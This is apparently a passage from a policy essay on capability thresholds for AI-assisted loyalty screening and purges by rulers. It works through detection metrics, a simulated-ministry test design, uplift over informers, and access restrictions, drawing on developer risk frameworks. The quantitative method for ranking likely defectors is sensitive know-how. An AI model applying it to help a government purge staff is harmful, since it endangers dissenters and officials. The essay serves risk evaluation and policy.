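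Predictive value also depends on the base rate, so the same model could be above the threshold in one country and below it in another. Developers need a measure that depends only on the model, because they have to decide on safeguards before they know who will use it.

### Better measures

Evaluators could use four other measures. The table applies them to the guard.

| Measure | Meaning | Result for the guard |
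|---|---|---|
| Disloyal people caught within a fixed purge budget | How many disloyal people are among a set number with the highest scores | 3.2 of 4, if the ruler removes 35 |
| Residual disloyalty | Disloyal share of those left after the purge | 0.5%, down from 2% |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.64 |
| Cost per person screened | Total cost of the screening divided by the number of people screened | About $12.50, on the assumption below |

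The first is probably the best single measure of danger, because it starts from how many people the ruler can remove. A ruler who can spare 35 guards wants to know how many plotters will be among the 35 removed. Evaluators should report results for several limits, such as 1, 5 and 20 per cent of a group, since one ruler may be able to replace a whole guard and another only a few officers.

Residual disloyalty shows how much danger remains. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, it is

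(1 − *s*) × *b* / ((1 − *s*) × *b* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*))

Evaluators will not know the base rate, *b*, but when disloyalty is rare they do not need it to estimate the proportional effect of a purge. The disloyal share of those who remain is then roughly *b* multiplied by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*), a ratio that equals 0.24 for the guards' test. The purge therefore cuts the disloyal share by about three-quarters, whether it starts at 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent.

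Youden's J, the measure of deterrence, changes with the cut-off, so evaluators should report its highest value across all cut-offs. They cannot tell from testing the software alone whether people know that their own behaviour affects their score.

Cost is the easiest to measure. If reviewing one guard's file cost a thousand times as much as one of Canale's AI reviews of a security alert, it would cost about $12.50, or $2,500 for all 200 guards. These figures leave out the cost of collecting the records and paying the staff who run the system. A low cost matters even if the test is no more accurate than an informer, because it lets the ruler screen people no informer ever reached.

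### Where the test data could come from

Evaluators could measure the cost of screening without data about disloyalty by running a trial on invented personnel files. For the other measures, they need a group of people whose loyalty they already know.

Evaluators could get some of this from consenting volunteers. They could set up a simulated ministry, ask a few participants to leak documents or recruit others to a plot, and test whether the model identifies them from their messages and computer logs. This would give the model's sensitivity and false positive rate, and therefore J, along with the number caught within a fixed budget. Estimating residual disloyalty would still require a base rate from elsewhere, but evaluators could report the factor by which the purge reduces disloyalty.

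Small trials would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model caught 32 of 40 volunteers playing plotters, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 65 to 90 per cent. The chance of catching all four disloyal guards would then range from 18 to 65 per cent. The volunteers would also have little to lose, so they might hide their plots less carefully than real plotters.

Public records cover cases with real stakes. Court judgments describe what convicted spies did, and the opened files of former secret police show what a regime knew about people before they turned against it. But the records mostly omit spies who were never caught. A model may also remember the answer to a famous case from its training, so evaluators would have to disguise the cases or use ones that became public after the model was trained.

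Neither source contains much about refusing orders. Researchers can ask volunteers whether they would fire on a crowd and check whether a model predicts their answers, but they can't ethically test whether the answers are true. Such a trial would measure how well a model predicts opinions, which are easier to predict than defection. A threshold based on it might therefore trigger a warning too early, although a ruler might be willing to purge people for their opinions anyway.

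Publishing these tests would also be risky, because a security service could use the simulated ministry to tune its own system. Evaluators could publish the scores but keep the test material private.

### Counting only what AI adds

Turkey's navy purged people using a spreadsheet, and a ruler willing to do the same does not need advanced AI. A threshold should therefore measure only how much a model improves on informers, family background and other older methods, because blaming the model for a danger that already exists would be misleading.

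AI developers already set weapons thresholds by comparing what people can do with a model to what they could do without it. Amazon's thresholds require "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons compares a team using the model with one that would otherwise have to recruit a rare specialist. For this comparison, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

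Suppose personnel files and reports from commanders already give the ruler an accuracy index of 0.70. By dismissing 35 guards, the ruler would remove 1.7 of the four plotters on average and all four 3 per cent of the time. If an AI system raised the index to 0.80, the ruler would remove 2.4 on average and all four 12 per cent of the time. The AI would increase the average by only 0.7 but quadruple the chance of removing every plotter.

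A model would cross a reasonable threshold if, given the records a government normally holds on its staff, it caught at least a third more disloyal people within a fixed purge budget than the best older method. It would also cross the threshold if it matched that method at no more than a tenth of the cost. The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but including cost has a precedent. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether models could replace all its researchers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

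How much AI adds to loyalty screening depends heavily on the older method it is compared with. AI would have added much less in East Germany than it would in a poor state with few informers. Most governments have nothing like the Stasi, so a cautious evaluator should compare AI with ordinary personnel files and a handful of informers.

Developers do add and revise thresholds. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and in May 2026 it revised another to match the threat better (Anthropic, 2026). The first is a useful precedent because the danger of loyalty screening also comes mainly from governments.

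But loyalty screening might not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A purge that kills people is severe and irreversible, and part of the capability could be measured on volunteers. Novelty is harder to show, since Stalin's police purged people using card catalogues. OpenAI would have to count a far cheaper way of doing an old thing as new.

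This approach also misses the harm a worthless AI test could do. Such a test would never trigger the alarm, because it would show no improvement over older methods, but it could still enlarge a purge, as Turkey's spreadsheet did, especially if commanders believed the test was accurate.

### Small guards and whole armies

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler may therefore gain more from ensuring that the guard and a few units near the capital are loyal than from purging distant garrisons just as thoroughly.

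The guards' test is much less useful for the army of 10,000 officers, 100 of them disloyal. It would flag 1,584 loyal officers and 80 disloyal ones, almost 17 per cent of the army, and the 20 disloyal officers it missed could still plot. The test would need a sensitivity of about 99.1 per cent, instead of 80, to have the same 41 per cent chance of catching every disloyal officer. Evaluators who tried the model only on a large army might conclude that it was too weak to matter, even though it would already be dangerous if used on the guard.

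Compared with older methods, however, AI adds more in a whole army than in a small guard. The commander of a 200-strong guard can know every member, choose them from trusted families and place informers among them, and AI may add little to that. Nobody can know 10,000 officers personally, so the ability to read every file at low cost adds much more.

A single threshold would therefore suit neither small units nor large institutions well. For small units, evaluators should measure how many more plotters AI catches than existing methods do within the ruler's budget. For armies and ministries, they should give more weight to cost per person and to how much disloyalty remains after screening, because mass refusals depend on how many people refuse, which makes removing every disloyal person less important.

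### Has AI already passed the threshold?

AI may already have crossed the threshold, depending on how closely real disloyalty resembles the tasks researchers have tested. If a model could identify disloyal guards as accurately as GPT-4o inferred Reddit users' politics, the ruler would have a 41 per cent chance of removing all four disloyal guards by dismissing about 42 guards. But if finding them is more like the lie-detection task on which four newer models did poorly, dismissing 76 guards would give the ruler a 4 per cent chance of removing all four, compared with 2 per cent if the 76 were chosen at random.

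The second trigger, matching an older method at a tenth of the cost, is easier to judge. It has probably been met for any regime whose older method is having clerks read files. With an AI assistant, a single Chinese intelligence office was already doing the work of many teams of analysts, although nobody has published its accuracy.

Sania and colleagues' comparison of six systems also suggests that waiting for better AI before acting would be a mistake. They conclude that the features that help governments act in authoritarian ways, such as merged government records, gaps in regulation and operators who ignore the rules, are "not necessarily tied to highly accurate or advanced AI systems". They therefore urge policymakers to treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as already a danger.

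China's police system in Xinjiang gathers information with advanced computer vision, but investigators found that it uses simple rules to select people for detention. Moscow's facial recognition system began as a way to pay for metro journeys. By 2022, the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests.

Sania and colleagues chose six systems with enough public documentation to study, and they accept that the findings cannot be widely generalised. They also did not compare the systems with more accurate versions, so the six cases cannot show that accuracy makes no difference. A crude system may be enough to detain many people, but a more accurate one may still be far more useful for finding four plotters in a guard. The study is better evidence that a low-accuracy system can do serious harm than that improving its accuracy would be harmless.

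A threshold low enough to include current models would also be hard to act on, because reading messages and drawing conclusions about the people who wrote them is ordinary text analysis. A company might use the same ability to sort complaints or find out why staff are leaving. Anthropic plans to have AI search records of its AI development for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. If nearly every general model crossed the threshold, the developer would have to restrict a lot of harmless work or ignore the threshold.

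Evaluators could reduce this problem by testing the whole task, from personnel files to a ranked list of people likely to defect. A model that could only recognise sarcasm in an email would then not trigger the threshold. But an engineer could build a loyalty screener out of several harmless-looking steps, so a model that failed the test on its own might still work well inside a larger system.

### Limiting use and access

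Rules about how a model is used can separate cases that tests of what it can do cannot. A bank checking whether an employee is stealing and a ruler checking whether a colonel admires a rival may use the same model in much the same way. The two cases differ in their purpose, in what happens to the person flagged, and in whether that person can challenge the result before an independent judge.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that capability thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve but mostly leave open who may obtain the resulting abilities. It proposes tiers of access, which could reuse existing thresholds and evaluations. For loyalty screening, a developer might let anyone analyse text but require special approval before a government could score its own staff in bulk. The developer could make approval depend on an outside audit, a working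 appeals process and a ban on inferring political opinions.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for sabotage by AI that depends partly on how a system is used. It applies to systems that have a certain level of ability, that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A similar threshold for loyalty screening could apply when a government connects a model to its personnel files and uses the model's scores to decide who keeps their job, even if the model has not improved.

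Such limits work only if someone enforces them. Requiring human review, for instance, may achieve little. Sania and colleagues report that analysts using Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as military targets, sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male, although the system misidentified about 10 per cent of people. A reviewer in a frightened security service would have even less reason to check a colonel's file carefully.

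Governments can also pressure developers to drop their limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). A government could apply the same kind of pressure over loyalty screening, though that dispute was not about it. Forethought recommends writing limits into government contracts and enforcing them technically. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but expects some, such as technically enforced contract terms, to be harder for one person to remove.

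Testing before deployment helps when officials are willing to act on the results. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after an evaluation showed it performed worse than the existing method. Sania and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set minimum performance standards before a pilot begins, which makes it easier for officials to abandon a bad system without embarrassment. But Amsterdam's officials did not want to accuse innocent people, and a ruler who did not mind doing so could look at similar results and choose a lower cut-off.

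Limits on use also fail once a government runs a model on its own machines, as the Malian state did with a surveillance system a consultant had built for it, because the developer can no longer see what the model is doing or withdraw access. Capability tests therefore matter most before a developer publishes a model's weights (the files needed to run it) or sells a finished screening system, since both decisions are hard to reverse.
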